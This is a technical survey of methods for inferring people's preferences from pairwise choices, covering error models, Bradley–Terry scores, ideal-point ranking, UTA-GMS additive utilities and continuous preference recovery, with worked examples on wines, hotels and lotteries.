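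For the same answers, a logistic curve makes the gap between A and B 2.96 times as large as the gap between B and C, while a normal curve makes it 2.68 times as large. This difference can change a decision. Suppose the observer uses the scores as utilities, and the person can have B for certain or take a lottery with a 26 percent chance of A and a 74 percent chance of C. The lottery is better than B if the chance of A is above 25.2 percent with the logistic curve, or above 27.1 percent with the normal one, so a 26 percent chance is enough only with the logistic curve.

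Comparing A with C directly is a weak test of which curve is right. The logistic curve predicts that the person will choose A 98.1 percent of the time and the normal curve predicts 98.8 percent, so it would take thousands of answers to tell them apart reliably. If the observer allows any increasing curve that treats the two options symmetrically, even unlimited answers about these three options show only that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. For any ratio of the first gap to the second above 1, some curve fits all three choice rates. Comparisons with more options would narrow the range of possible ratios, because the same curve would have to fit more rates.

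If people err at the same rate on every pair, the frequencies of their choices contain no information about how strongly they prefer one option to another. Errors reveal strength of preference only if people err more often when the difference is smaller, and any estimate of that strength depends on an assumption about how much more often. Systematic errors pose a further problem, which a later section covers.

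### Recovering expected utility from lottery choices

Lotteries provide information about utility gaps through the stated probabilities instead of the error rate. Chen and Liu combine the two sources. In their model, a person compares the expected utilities of two lotteries over sums of money and chooses W over Y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)])/σ).

Here E[u(W)] is the probability-weighted average utility of W's payoffs, and σ measures how erratic the person's choices are. Doubling both u and σ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot separate them. Chen and Liu set the utility of the lowest payoff to 0 and the highest to 1, so they can estimate σ together with the utilities in between.

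They also show which questions the observer has to ask. Suppose the payoffs are 0, 50 and 100 euros, and the person chooses 50 euros for certain over a coin toss between 0 and 100 73 percent of the time. The utility of 50 euros may be 0.6 with σ at 0.1, or 0.7 with σ at 0.2, since both give the same rate. Repeating the question won't distinguish the two cases, but offering 50 euros against a 25 percent chance of 100 can. The person should then take the 50 euros 97 percent of the time if their utility is 0.6, and 90 percent of the time if it is 0.7. In general, the estimate is unique if the lottery pairs differ in enough independent ways, one for each payoff above the lowest, and the answers aren't so erratic that the best estimate of σ is infinite.

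Even a perfect estimate covers only the payoffs that occur in the lotteries. If 50 euros has a utility of 0.6, the answers are consistent with any utility between 0.6 and 1 for 75 euros. Chen and Liu narrow this range by assuming that the person dislikes risk, which means that each additional euro adds less utility than the one before. The utility of 75 euros must then lie between 0.8 and 0.9. If the person enjoys gambling, this assumption would exclude the true utility.

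Chen and Liu prove that, with suitable lotteries, the error in the estimated utilities (measured in units of σ) shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers. For values between the payoffs, the error also depends on how far apart the payoffs are. In their tests on a simulated decision-maker, adding assumptions about the shape of the utility function improved the estimates. The decision-maker satisfied those assumptions by design, so the tests don't show how well the method works for people who violate them.

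### What one score per option adds

Models such as Bradley–Terry describe n options with n scores. A free pairwise model estimates a separate choice probability for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. It can represent a person who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 percent of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for this person are all equal, so the model predicts 50 percent for every pair.

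Heckel and colleagues found in 2016 that assuming such a score model helps an adaptive observer little if all choice rates stay within fixed limits, such as 25 and 75 percent, and the error curve is smooth. Knowing the curve then reduces the number of questions needed for a ranking by at most a logarithmic factor. The reduction can be larger if the person almost never errs. In that case, finding the best option takes on the order of n log n questions with a sorting procedure, but n² log n with the procedure that compares options with random opponents.

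*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about models trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. It considers K responses to one prompt, with the same number of answers for every pair, and assumes that the probability of choosing one response over another is one half plus the difference between their scores. A free pairwise model estimates each probability only from the answers about that pair. A single-score model estimates each response's score from all K − 1 pairs that include it, and its guaranteed margin of error is smaller by a factor of about √K. With 100 responses and 100 answers per pair, the paper's formulas guarantee with 95 percent confidence that every estimated probability is within 0.25 of the truth for the free model and within 0.04 for the single-score model. The free model would need about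 37 times as many answers to match the single-score model's guarantee.

Both results can hold because they concern different tasks. Ranking by win rate requires one number per option, which Heckel and colleagues estimate by pooling the option's answers against many opponents, without assuming a score model. Formenti and colleagues want the probability for every pair, which for 100 responses means 4,950 numbers. Averaging over opponents would obscure the differences between pairs that a free model is meant to capture. Answers about one pair can therefore improve the estimate for another only under an assumption that connects the pairs.

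The assumption matters most when many pairs have no answers. If people compare 100 options only along a chain (option 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on), a single-score model can use the answers about those 99 pairs to predict the other 4,851. A free pairwise model has no data on the others. Anyone who needs a complete ordering has to rank these pairs somehow, though some observers would prefer to leave them open.

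If the assumption is wrong, the errors can be large. Heckel and colleagues started from a Bradley–Terry model of ten options and replaced an increasing share of the choice probabilities with random numbers. As that share grew, two procedures designed for such models more often failed to find the option with the highest win rate, while the researchers' own procedure continued to find it.

A score model can rank two options in the opposite order from the majority's direct choice between them. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, people choose A over B three times out of five, A over C three times out of five, and B over C ten times out of eleven. The majority ranks A first, B second and C third. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.32 for B, 0 for A and −1.26 for C, which puts B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. When Noothigattu and colleagues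 drew the choice rates for three options at random, requiring the majorities to form a consistent ordering, the Bradley–Terry model gave a different ordering in 16.6 percent of cases.

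## Ranking options by their distance from an ideal point

Sorting procedures and score models need no information about the options. An observer who knows how sweet and how acidic each wine is can learn more from every answer, if the person's preferences depend on those features in a known way. In the ideal-point model, which comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, each option is a point in a space with one dimension for each of d features, and the person prefers whichever option is closer to an ideal point. The observer knows where the options are but not where the ideal point is. Each feature then has an ideal level, and too much of it can be as bad as too little, as Massimino and Davenport (2018) point out in *As you like it*. *PAL* (2024) proposes using the model to train AI systems on the preferences of people who disagree with one another.

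Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how many questions this observer needs. With 100 options and two features, the minimum is 24, compared with 525 when any ordering is possible.

### How an answer locates the ideal point

Suppose tasters have rated four wines for sweetness and acidity, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Wine A is at (0, 0), B at (10, 0), C at (0, 10) and D at (3, 2). The points equally far from A and B form the line where sweetness is 5. A person who prefers A to B therefore has an ideal sweetness below 5, but their ideal acidity could be any value.

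Every comparison works this way. For an ideal point x and two options p and q, the difference between the squared distances is

‖x − q‖² − ‖x − p‖² = 2(p − q)·x + ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

The square of x cancels, so the boundary between "p over q" and "q over p" is flat. It is a line with two features and a plane with three, and this section calls it a dividing plane in any number of dimensions.

The dividing planes of all the pairs cut the space into cells. Two ideal points produce the same ordering exactly when they lie in the same cell, so each cell corresponds to one ordering, and an ordering without a cell is impossible under the model. In the example, D lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, so no ideal point is farther from D than from all three corners. D can therefore never come last, which excludes 6 of the 24 orderings. The other 18 all have a cell.

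### Counting the possible orderings

Let Q(n, d) be the number of cells for n options in d dimensions. Adding the last option creates n − 1 new dividing planes, one for each earlier option. The other planes cut each new one into Q(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and every piece splits an existing cell in two. This gives the recursion

Q(n, d) = (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1) + Q(n − 1, d),

with Q(1, d) = 1 and Q(n, 0) = 1. Three options on a line have 4 cells and three options in the plane have 6, so four options in the plane have 3 × 4 + 6 = 18.

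For long lists, the number of orderings grows roughly as n^(2d)/(2^d × d!), which is far slower than n!. The logarithm of the count gives the minimum number of questions in the worst case, as it did for sorting, and this minimum grows as 2d log₂ n. For 100 options the figures are:

| Features | Possible orderings | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,951 | 13 |
| 2 | 12,092,026 | 24 |
| 3 | 19,422,155,776 | 35 |
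| 99 or more | 100! (about 9 × 10^157) | 525 |

The last row shows that the model allows every ordering once there are enough features. The counts are maxima, reached when no pattern in the options' positions makes dividing planes coincide. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021) proved in *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* that the smallest possible count is 2n − 2, or 198 orderings for 100 options. Options equally spaced along a line give this minimum.

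Even all 4,950 answers determine only which cell contains the ideal point, not its exact position. The point's position within the cell doesn't affect the ranking of these options, but it can matter when a new option is added and its dividing planes cut the cell. Massimino and Davenport show that if the observer can draw new pairs at random from a suitable distribution, locating the ideal point to within a distance ε takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to d/ε.

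### Why some orderings still take n − 1 questions

With one feature, the observer can keep the number of questions to the minimum by repeatedly halving the range that contains the ideal point. With two or more features, some orderings take many more questions to identify.

Sorting requires a question about every pair of neighbours, but in the ideal-point model some of these questions may be unnecessary, because swapping the two neighbours would produce an ordering that has no cell. A pair needs a direct comparison only if its dividing plane forms a side of the ordering's cell. For 100 options in the plane, the recursion implies that a cell has just under four sides on average, so about four answers are typically enough to confirm an ordering, instead of 99.

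But some cells have many more sides. The full version of *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* places the options along a parabola and finds a cell with n − 1 sides. If the ideal point lies in that cell, any two neighbours in the ranking could be swapped, so the observer has to ask about every such pair.

The model can need fewer than n − 1 questions only because it makes most orderings impossible, not just very unlikely. In *A note on average-case sorting*, Moran and Yehudayoff prove that about H + 2n questions are enough, on average, for an observer who knows the probability of every ordering. H is the entropy of the distribution, which measures in bits how uncertain the ordering is. But if every ordering has a nonzero probability, the observer always needs at least n − 1 questions. Fewer answers leave the options in at least two groups with no comparison between them, so more than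 one ordering still fits.

### Asking only what the answers leave open

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the options in random order and compares each new one with those already ranked. For each pair, it first checks whether the pair's dividing plane cuts the region where the ideal point can still be. If it does, either answer is possible, so the algorithm requests the comparison. Otherwise, the whole region lies on one side of the plane, and the algorithm infers the answer. For the four wines, D cannot come last, so "A over D" and "B over D" imply "D over C". Transitivity alone would imply nothing about C.

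As the algorithm ranks more options, the region shrinks and fewer planes cut it. After k options, the chance that a given question about the next one is still open is on the order of 2d/k². There are k such questions, so the next option requires about 2d/k of them, up to a constant factor. Adding this up over all options gives an average of at most

2d log₂(2d) + 2d × a × log n,

where a is a constant that Jamieson and Nowak don't calculate. The result assumes that the observer knows the positions, that every answer is correct, and that all the possible orderings are equally likely. If no ordering is more than c times as likely as that, the average is at most c times as large.

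Choosing the pairs at random would lose almost all of this advantage, because the chosen pairs must include the few that form the sides of the cell, and the observer doesn't know in advance which those are. A random questionnaire needs at least 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs to have an even chance of determining the ordering of 100 options in the plane.

Jamieson and Nowak tested the algorithm on 100 simulated options with between 1 and 100 features, drawing new positions and a new ideal point 25 times for each number of features. The algorithm never asked more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions. They drew the ideal points evenly from the space, which makes orderings with large cells more likely, so the test did not meet the strict condition that all orderings be equally likely.

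### Wrong answers

If errors are independent, the observer can again use the majority answer, now taken from R answers to each open question. When each answer is wrong with probability p, the whole ordering is correct with probability at least 1 − 2n log₂ n × e^(−(1 − 2p)²R/2). For 100 options and p = 0.1, R = 32 is enough for 95 percent confidence.

A person who repeats the same mistakes requires a different method. If option Z ranks between X and Y, then comparing X with Z, or Z with Y, should point the same way as comparing X with Y. The algorithm can therefore replace repetitions with a vote over such options. Since the options between X and Y aren't known in advance, it collects candidates whose order relative to X or Y is still open, each of which lies between them with probability at least one third. If it finds fewer than R candidates, it sets the new option aside. The theorem for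 this version guarantees a correct order for at least n/(2R + 1) of the n options, which is only four when R = 15 and n = 100. With these values and p = 0.1, even that guarantee is empty, because the formula for the probability of success falls below zero.

The evidence for this version therefore comes from an experiment, in which Jamieson and Nowak set R to 15. They used 100 sonar recordings and people's judgments of how similar each pair sounded. Each recording served once as the ideal point, and the algorithm had to rank the others by their similarity to it. On a two-dimensional map, it asked about 14.5 percent of the pairs and ordered 31 percent of all pairs differently from the human judgments. With three dimensions, it asked about 18.5 percent and disagreed on 29 percent. Ranking by the map distances alone, without asking any questions, gave 23 percent disagreement in two dimensions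 and 21 percent in three. Asking few questions thus added only eight percentage points of disagreement on either map, and the rest came from the map's poor fit or from inconsistent judgments. The savings were modest. Asking about 14.5 percent of the pairs takes about 700 questions, more than the 573 that insertion needs for 100 options, although insertion offers no protection against errors.

Jamieson and Nowak had computed the map from the same similarity judgments, and the question counts leave out the judgments needed to build it. In *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, they prove that learning a map from answers to questions such as "is A more like B or like C?" takes at least on the order of d × n × log n answers. This is about n times as many as ranking the options for one person, so the approach makes most sense when many people share one map.

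How often people err may also depend on where the options lie relative to the ideal point. In a common version of the model, the log-odds of choosing p over q are proportional to the difference between their squared distances from the ideal point, so a choice between options at squared distances of 1 and 4 is exactly as reliable as one between options at 101 and 104. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also find it hard to compare very different options, and they let the noise grow with distance from the ideal point. With a logistic curve and their noise parameter at 0.5, the person chooses the nearer option 81 percent of the time when the squared distances are 1 and 4, and 51 percent of the time when they are 101 and 104. Their procedure therefore favours pairs that are neither too similar nor too different.

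### When a feature is missing

Suppose D tastes strongly of oak, which the person dislikes and the tasters never rated. On an oak scale, D would score 9 and the other wines 0. The person's ideal wine has sweetness 4, acidity 3 and no oak. The squared distances are then 25 for A, 45 for B, 65 for C and 83 for D, so the true ordering is A, B, C, D. No ideal point on the map without oak puts D last.

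If the algorithm takes the wines in alphabetical order, the person answers five questions truthfully. The algorithm then fills in "D over C" and returns A, B, D, C. If it takes them in the order D, C, A, B, the person answers only three questions. The answers establish that A ranks above C and C above D, and the algorithm infers that B must be last, although B is the person's second choice.

Like the insertion procedure, the algorithm uses only comparisons whose answers cannot contradict the earlier ones, so it cannot detect either mistake. To test the model, the observer has to ask about pairs whose order the model and the earlier answers already imply. Here the answer "C over D" would reveal the problem, because no ideal point is consistent with "A over D", "B over D" and "C over D" together. By Helly's theorem, every contradictory set of answers in d dimensions has a contradictory subset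 of at most d + 1 answers, which means at most three in the plane. The observer can also test the model by running the algorithm again with the options in a different order, since the two runs above return different orderings.

Random checks can find widespread mistakes in the filled-in answers. If 5 percent of those answers are wrong and the person answers without error, 60 checks will find at least one mistake about 95 percent of the time. If the person also makes errors, a single contradiction proves little, and the observer has to show that contradictions occur more often than those errors would explain. The observer can't show this with the sonar data, because the disagreement with the map could come from missing dimensions or from mistakes in the judgments.

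Testing is harder still when the map is unknown. Peters (2016) proved in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* that, with two or more dimensions, no finite list of forbidden patterns is enough to identify every set of rankings that no map can reproduce.

Other errors go unnoticed even if the observer asks about every pair. Suppose D's oak score is 6 instead of 9. Its squared distance falls to 38, and the person's ordering becomes A, D, B, C, which is possible on the map. All six answers fit the model, and the ranking is correct. But in the model, the person's preference for A over D comes from sweetness and acidity, so the model's ideal point is in the wrong cell. If the person's ideal wine, an unoaked wine E with sweetness 4 and acidity 3, is then added, the algorithm ranks it below both A and D without asking the person.

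Weighting the features wrongly can cause the same kind of mistake. If a person cares more about acidity than sweetness, the observer has to stretch the map along the acidity axis before measuring distances. *One for All* (2022) shows how to learn the weights together with the ideal points. This takes on the order of d² comparisons for one person, but only d per person if many people share the same weights.

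The observer can reduce the risk of missing a relevant feature by including more features, but must then ask more questions. How many features are enough depends on the preferences. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (Chatziafratis and Indyk, 2023) shows that a map may need at least n/2 dimensions in the worst case to reproduce every judgment of the form "A is closer to B than to C" among n items. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) derives minimum average errors for maps with too few dimensions, but its proofs assume that all orderings are equally common. Real preferences are usually more alike, so these figures may not apply.

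## A decision aid that keeps every utility function that fits

A criterion, unlike a feature in the ideal-point model, is something people want as much of as possible, such as the comfort or location of a hotel. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) introduced UTA-GMS, a method for ranking options by several criteria. It keeps every utility function of a certain form that fits the given comparisons, and separates the rankings that hold under all these functions from those that hold under only some.

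### From answers to linear constraints

UTA-GMS assumes that utility is additive. Each criterion contributes an amount that depends only on the option's level on that criterion, and the utility of an option X is the sum of these amounts:

U(X) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

The functions u₁ to uₙ may have any shape as long as they never fall when the level rises. The unknowns are their values at the levels that occur among the options, and these values must satisfy four kinds of constraint:

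- Each function is 0 at the lowest level of its criterion, and an option with the highest level on every criterion has a utility of 1.
- No function falls from one level to the next.
- For each answer "X over Y", U(X) is at least U(Y) + ε, where ε is a tiny positive number.
- For each pair that the person considers equally good, the two utilities are equal.

These constraints are all linear, so linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the smallest and largest values of U(X) − U(Y) among all fitting functions. If the smallest value is zero or more, every fitting function makes X at least as good as Y, so X is necessarily preferred to Y. If the largest value is zero or more, at least one fitting function does, so X is possibly preferred to Y.

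Before the first answer, X is necessarily preferred to Y only if X is at least as good on every criterion. Greco and colleagues show that answers that this rule doesn't already imply add pairs to the necessary ranking and remove pairs from the possible ranking, so the two converge.

### Nine hotels and one answer

Suppose nine hotels have every combination of the levels 0, 1 and 2 for comfort and location. Hotel (2,0) has comfort 2 and location 0, and each higher level adds some utility. In 27 of the 36 pairs, one hotel is at least as good on both criteria, so only the order within the other nine pairs is undetermined. The person then answers one comparison, preferring (2,0) to (0,2).

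Let c₁ and c₂ be the utility gained by raising comfort from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and let l₁ and l₂ be the corresponding gains for location. The answer means that c₁ + c₂ is greater than l₁ + l₂. Then c₁ + c₂ is also greater than l₁ alone, so (2,0) is necessarily preferred to (0,1).

The order of (1,0) and (0,1) depends on whether c₁ is greater than l₁, and the order of (2,1) and (1,2) depends on whether c₂ is greater than l₂. The answer settles neither. One fitting function has comfort gains of 3 and 1 and location gains of 1 and 2. Another has comfort gains of 1 and 3 and location gains of 2 and 1. They disagree about both pairs:

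| Hotels | Utilities, first function | Utilities, second function |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) and (0,2) | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| (2,1) and (1,2) | 5 and 6 | 6 and 4 |

(Dividing all these utilities by 7 would give the best hotel a utility of 1, as UTA-GMS requires, without changing any ranking.)

If each criterion's value must be proportional to its level, the two comfort gains are equal, and so are the two location gains. The same answer then implies that a step in comfort is worth more than a step in location, which settles all three pairs: (2,0) over (0,1), (1,0) over (0,1), and (2,1) over (1,2). The person has given no further answers, so the last two rankings come from the assumption of proportionality.

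Possible preference is not an ordering, because it need not be transitive. After the answer, some fitting functions make (0,2) at least as good as (1,1), and others make (1,1) at least as good as (2,0). No fitting function does both, because it would then make (0,2) at least as good as (2,0), which the answer rules out.

### The region of fitting functions

The four gains in the hotel example cannot be negative, and in UTA-GMS they add up to 1, so the possible functions form a tetrahedron with one corner for each gain. The answer "(2,0) over (0,2)" cuts the tetrahedron in half along a plane, much as a comparison divides the space of ideal points. If the total isn't fixed, the region is a cone, because multiplying every gain by the same positive number changes no ranking. Aryal describes each further answer as intersecting such a cone with a half-space, and proposes measuring the remaining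 ambiguity by the solid angle of what is left.

The region is always convex, meaning that any weighted average of two fitting functions also fits. If both functions give X a higher utility than Y, so does their average. A pair is open when the plane on which its two options tie passes through the interior of the region, because fitting functions then lie on both sides.

In this example, finitely many strict answers can never reduce the region to one function and its multiples, because a function that satisfies every strict inequality still does so after a small enough change to any of the gains. Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux*, use the same geometry for grids of any size, where each strict additive ordering corresponds to a full-dimensional region of functions. So even a ranking of all nine hotels doesn't determine the exact sizes of the gains.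 With proportional criteria, the complete ordering may show only that a step in comfort is worth between one and two steps in location.

Ties can reduce the region to a single function, because each independent tie removes one dimension. Suppose the person considers (1,0) as good as (0,1), (0,2) as good as (1,1), and (2,0) as good as (1,2). The first tie makes c₁ equal to l₁, the second makes l₂ equal to c₁, and the third makes c₂ twice as large as c₁. The gains c₁, c₂, l₁ and l₂ are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1 : 1, and only the scale is arbitrary. However, if the person says "equally good" when there is a small difference, the method will exclude the true function.

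Greco and colleagues also let the person make statements such as "I prefer X to Y more strongly than Z to W", which add linear constraints on utility differences. Such a statement can rule out more utility functions even after the person has ranked every pair.

### What additivity rules out

Suppose the person gives three answers about the hotels: "(2,0) over (0,2)", "(0,1) over (1,0)" and "(1,2) over (2,1)". These answers are consistent with preferring more comfort and a better location, and they don't form a cycle. But no additive function fits them, because the first answer requires c₁ + c₂ > l₁ + l₂, while the other two require c₁ < l₁ and c₂ < l₂. Someone may give these answers if a good location is worth more to them once the hotel is reasonably comfortable.

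These answers violate a cancellation condition. Comfort levels 0, 1 and 2 each appear once among the preferred hotels and once among the others, and so do location levels 0, 1 and 2. Any additive function therefore gives the two groups the same total utility. But each preferred hotel must have a higher utility than the hotel it was compared with, so the preferred group would need a higher total. The cancellation conditions exclude every set of comparisons that balances in this way, including sets that repeat a comparison. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, explains that an ordering of all combinations of levels has an additive utility function exactly when it satisfies all of these conditions.

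How much additivity rules out depends on the number of levels. Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, studied an equivalent problem about sums of two lists of numbers. For two criteria with three levels each, 42 strict orderings respect both criteria. Six of them contain the pattern above or its reverse, and the other 36 are additive. The table shows what each assumption adds in the hotel example:

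| Assumption | Possible orderings | Minimum questions, worst case | Orderings left after "(2,0) over (0,2)" | Pairs still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher levels are better | 42 | 6 | 21 | 6 |
| Utility is also additive | 36 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Each criterion also counts in proportion to its level | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Additivity alone settles no further pair after the first answer, but it can settle more once answers are combined. If the person also answers "(0,1) over (1,0)", additivity implies "(2,1) over (1,2)", which does not follow from transitivity and the two criteria.

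With four levels on each of the two criteria, only 6,660 of the 24,024 orderings that respect both criteria are additive. For n levels, Araujo and colleagues prove that the number of additive orderings grows roughly as n^(4n) and that their share of all such orderings tends to zero. By the halving argument, a long scale then needs at least about 4n log₂ n questions, compared with about n² log₂ n without additivity. If one criterion has only two levels, every strict ordering that respects both criteria is additive.

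Slinko reports Peter Fishburn's result that every non-additive ordering of a four-by-four grid contains a contradictory set of at most four different comparisons. But no finite list of cancellation conditions is enough to guarantee additivity for grids of every size.

The problem also arises when people choose among bundles of items, where each criterion records whether an item is in the bundle. It is natural to require that adding the same item to two bundles never reverses the preference between them. With up to four desirable items, every strict ordering that meets this requirement is additive, meaning that it ranks bundles by the sum of their items' values. With five items, some are not. In an example from Slinko, a person prefers {4} to {1, 3}, {2, 3} to {1, 4}, {1, 5} to {3, 4}, and {1, 3, 4} to {2, 5}. Each item appears equally often in the preferred bundles and the rejected ones,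 so no item values can fit all four answers.

If no additive function fits, UTA-GMS can search for the smallest set of answers whose removal would allow one to fit. In the hotel example, removing any one of the three answers is enough. The search does not show which answer is wrong, or whether any of them is. Greco and colleagues point out that the person may have made a mistake, changed their mind, used a criterion missing from the list, or had preferences that aren't additive. The user can also keep all functions whose error stays within a chosen limit, although these may contradict some of the answers.

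An observer who stops after the first two hotel answers would miss the contradiction and wrongly infer "(2,1) over (1,2)". Greco and colleagues therefore intend the method to be interactive, so that the user sees the necessary ranking after each round of answers and can object to it.

### Keeping the whole set or choosing one function

Greco and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional chief executive who has to hire a sales manager from 15 candidates, each scored on sales management experience, international experience and human qualities. One candidate is at least as good as the other on all three criteria in only 23 of the 105 pairs. The executive has met four of the candidates and considers Ferret and Frechet equally good, Fourny worse than both, and Fleichman worse still. Together with the scores, these judgments rank 34 pairs. Transitivity accounts for all 11 new pairs, and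 71 pairs remain unranked.

This may be enough to make the decision. Under every fitting function, Ferret and Frechet are at least as good as nine of the other candidates, so only Bassama, Calvet, Petron and Varlot could still be better. The executive can interview these four and ignore the order of the rest. Someone who needs a complete ranking, for example to fill several posts in turn, would have to answer many more questions or choose one of the fitting functions.

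UTA, the older method on which UTA-GMS is based, chooses one function and uses it to rank every pair. Greco and colleagues object that this choice is either arbitrary or left to users, most of whom cannot easily judge the shapes of the functions. In the hotel example, a user who received only the first function would see (1,0) ranked above (0,1) and could not tell that another function fits equally well and reverses that order.

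A compromise is to calculate what share of the fitting functions ranks X above Y. If every point in the halved tetrahedron is equally likely, 75 percent of the functions rank (1,0) above (0,1). If the 18 remaining orderings are equally likely instead, the figure is 72 percent. Neither weighting comes from the person's answers. In Wójcik (2024), *Experimental analysis of the properties of models and decision support methods*, methods that used such shares gave the most robust single recommendations. In the same experiments, models that could represent more kinds of preference gave less robust recommendations.

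Restricting the class of functions also fills the gaps, but it can make the ranking look more certain than it is. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) ranks European countries with a related method. When it requires each criterion to contribute in proportion to its level, the necessary ranking becomes complete, but no function in this narrower class fits the original judgments exactly. The ranking is complete because the class allows so little variation between functions, and the poor fit is a reason to doubt the class.

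Asking better questions reduces the gaps in the ordering without narrowing the class of utility functions. Because checking every possible sequence of questions and answers is impractical, Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017), in *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models*, tested simpler rules for choosing the next question. Some of these rules used the number of necessary preferences an answer would add, and others used the shares of fitting functions. Several rules worked well in simulations, and an experiment in which 101 people ranked ten mobile phone packages on four criteria supported this result.

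If the person cannot answer any more questions, a cautious user could choose the option whose lowest utility across the fitting functions is highest. This rule, discussed later for rewards, requires a common scale for the functions, which the answers don't provide. Keeping the whole set still shows the user which pairs the answers and additivity have settled, whereas a ranking from one function doesn't distinguish settled pairs from unsettled ones.

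## Estimating preferences over a continuous range of options

A lottery can offer a prize with any probability from 0 to 1, and a savings plan can divide spending between years in any proportion. An observer can ask a person to compare only finitely many of these options, so almost every pair remains uncompared. Chambers and colleagues worked out when the preferences that fit the person's answers approach the person's true preference as the number of answers grows.

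### Testing and bounding consumers' preferences

Economists first studied this kind of problem with purchases instead of pairwise questions. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test whether any utility function fits a finite list of purchases. Suppose apples and loaves cost 1 euro each, and a shopper buys 6 apples and 4 loaves for 10 euros. The shopper could have bought 4 apples and 5 loaves for 9 euros, so if more of both goods is better, the first bundle must be strictly better than the second. Later, loaves cost 3 euros and apples still cost 1. The shopper buys 4 apples and 5 loaves for 19 euros, although 6 apples and 4 loaves would have cost 18. By the same reasoning, the second bundle must be strictly better than the first, so no utility function that rises with both goods fits both purchases.

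Afriat proved that if the purchases contain no such contradiction, and no longer cycle of the same kind, then some utility function fits them. This function can always be chosen to be concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less utility, so no finite list of purchases can refute concavity.

In 1982 Hal Varian used consumers' purchases to set bounds on their preferences. For any bundle, some other bundles are worse under every preference that fits the purchases, some are better under every such preference, and the order of the rest remains open. The necessary ranking in UTA-GMS follows the same idea. These bounds don't show whether the open region disappears as purchases accumulate. Andreu Mas-Colell gave conditions in 1978 under which the preferences that fit the purchases converge to a single one, and Chambers and colleagues ask the same question about pairwise comparisons.

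In the experiment, the observer repeatedly asks the person to pick one option from a pair. After each answer, the observer selects from the admissible class a preference that fits all the answers so far. As before, a pick shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the other. All preferences in the class are continuous, which means that if X is strictly better than Y, options close enough to X are strictly better than options close enough to Y.

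### A perfect fit that never approaches the truth

Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, and suppose the person prefers larger numbers. For any whole number k from 2 upwards, consider the utility function

u_k(x) = 1 − kx for x up to 1/k, and u_k(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) for larger x.

Suppose a person always prefers the larger of two options between 0 and 1. The utility function u_k falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/k, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, so it ranks 0 joint best with 1. If an observer has asked about all 45 pairs among 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, then u₁₀ fits every answer because it rises all the way from 0.1 to 1, but it makes 0.05 as good as 0.55. The answer to a question about 0.01 and 0.5 would rule out u₁₀, but u₁₀₀ would still fit. For any finite set of non-zero options, u_k fits every answer once 1/k is no larger than the smallest option.

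As k grows, the region of mistakes shrinks towards 0, but the mistake about 0 itself remains. Just next to 0, u_k takes every value between 0 and 1, so in the limit 0 is as good as every other number.

Asking about 0 directly would rule out these functions, but others would fit the new answers. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to “Recovering Preferences from Finite Data”*, construct a zigzag utility function that can fit the answers to any finite set of questions. Suppose the observer has asked about all pairs among 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function gives these eleven options utilities between −1/2 and 1/2, in the order the answers give. Between each two neighbours, it rises in a straight line to 1 a third of the way along, falls in a straight line to −1 two thirds of the way along, then rises in a straight line to the next option's utility. This function fits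 all 55 answers, yet it ranks about 0.333 above 1 and about 0.367 below 0.

Asking more questions only moves the zigzags closer together. In the limit, the function ranks some pairs of options right beside any two options one way and other such pairs the opposite way. The estimates therefore converge to total indifference, whatever the person actually prefers.

Underdetermination by finite data differs from non-identifiability because unlimited answers would settle the preference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, consider questions about all the fractions strictly between 0 and 1. If the preference is continuous, the answers together imply that 1 is at least as good as 0. But any finite number of those answers also fits a continuous preference that ranks 0 strictly above 1. Koopmans's thought experiment would not reveal this difficulty because it starts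 from unlimited data.

### Conditions that make the estimates converge

Chambers and colleagues require every preference in the class to be locally strict. This means that whenever X is at least as good as Y, there are options X′ and Y′, as close as we like to X and Y respectively, such that X′ is strictly better than Y′. This allows ordinary ties but not whole regions of equally good options. If such regions were allowed, answers about options within one could not rule out indifference between them, which is the same problem as with total indifference.

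If preferences are locally strict, then for any two different preferences, some pairwise comparison can distinguish them. Suppose one preference ranks X at least as high as Y and the other ranks Y strictly higher. Then the two preferences rank some pair close to X and Y in strictly opposite directions. By continuity, they also disagree about every pair close enough to that one.

The observer still has to ask a question in that region, because the preference inside any gap left by the questions could be almost anything. The options used must therefore come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer must eventually compare every pair of options used. For the interval from 0 to 1, it is enough to go through the fractions by increasing denominator and compare each new one with all the earlier ones.

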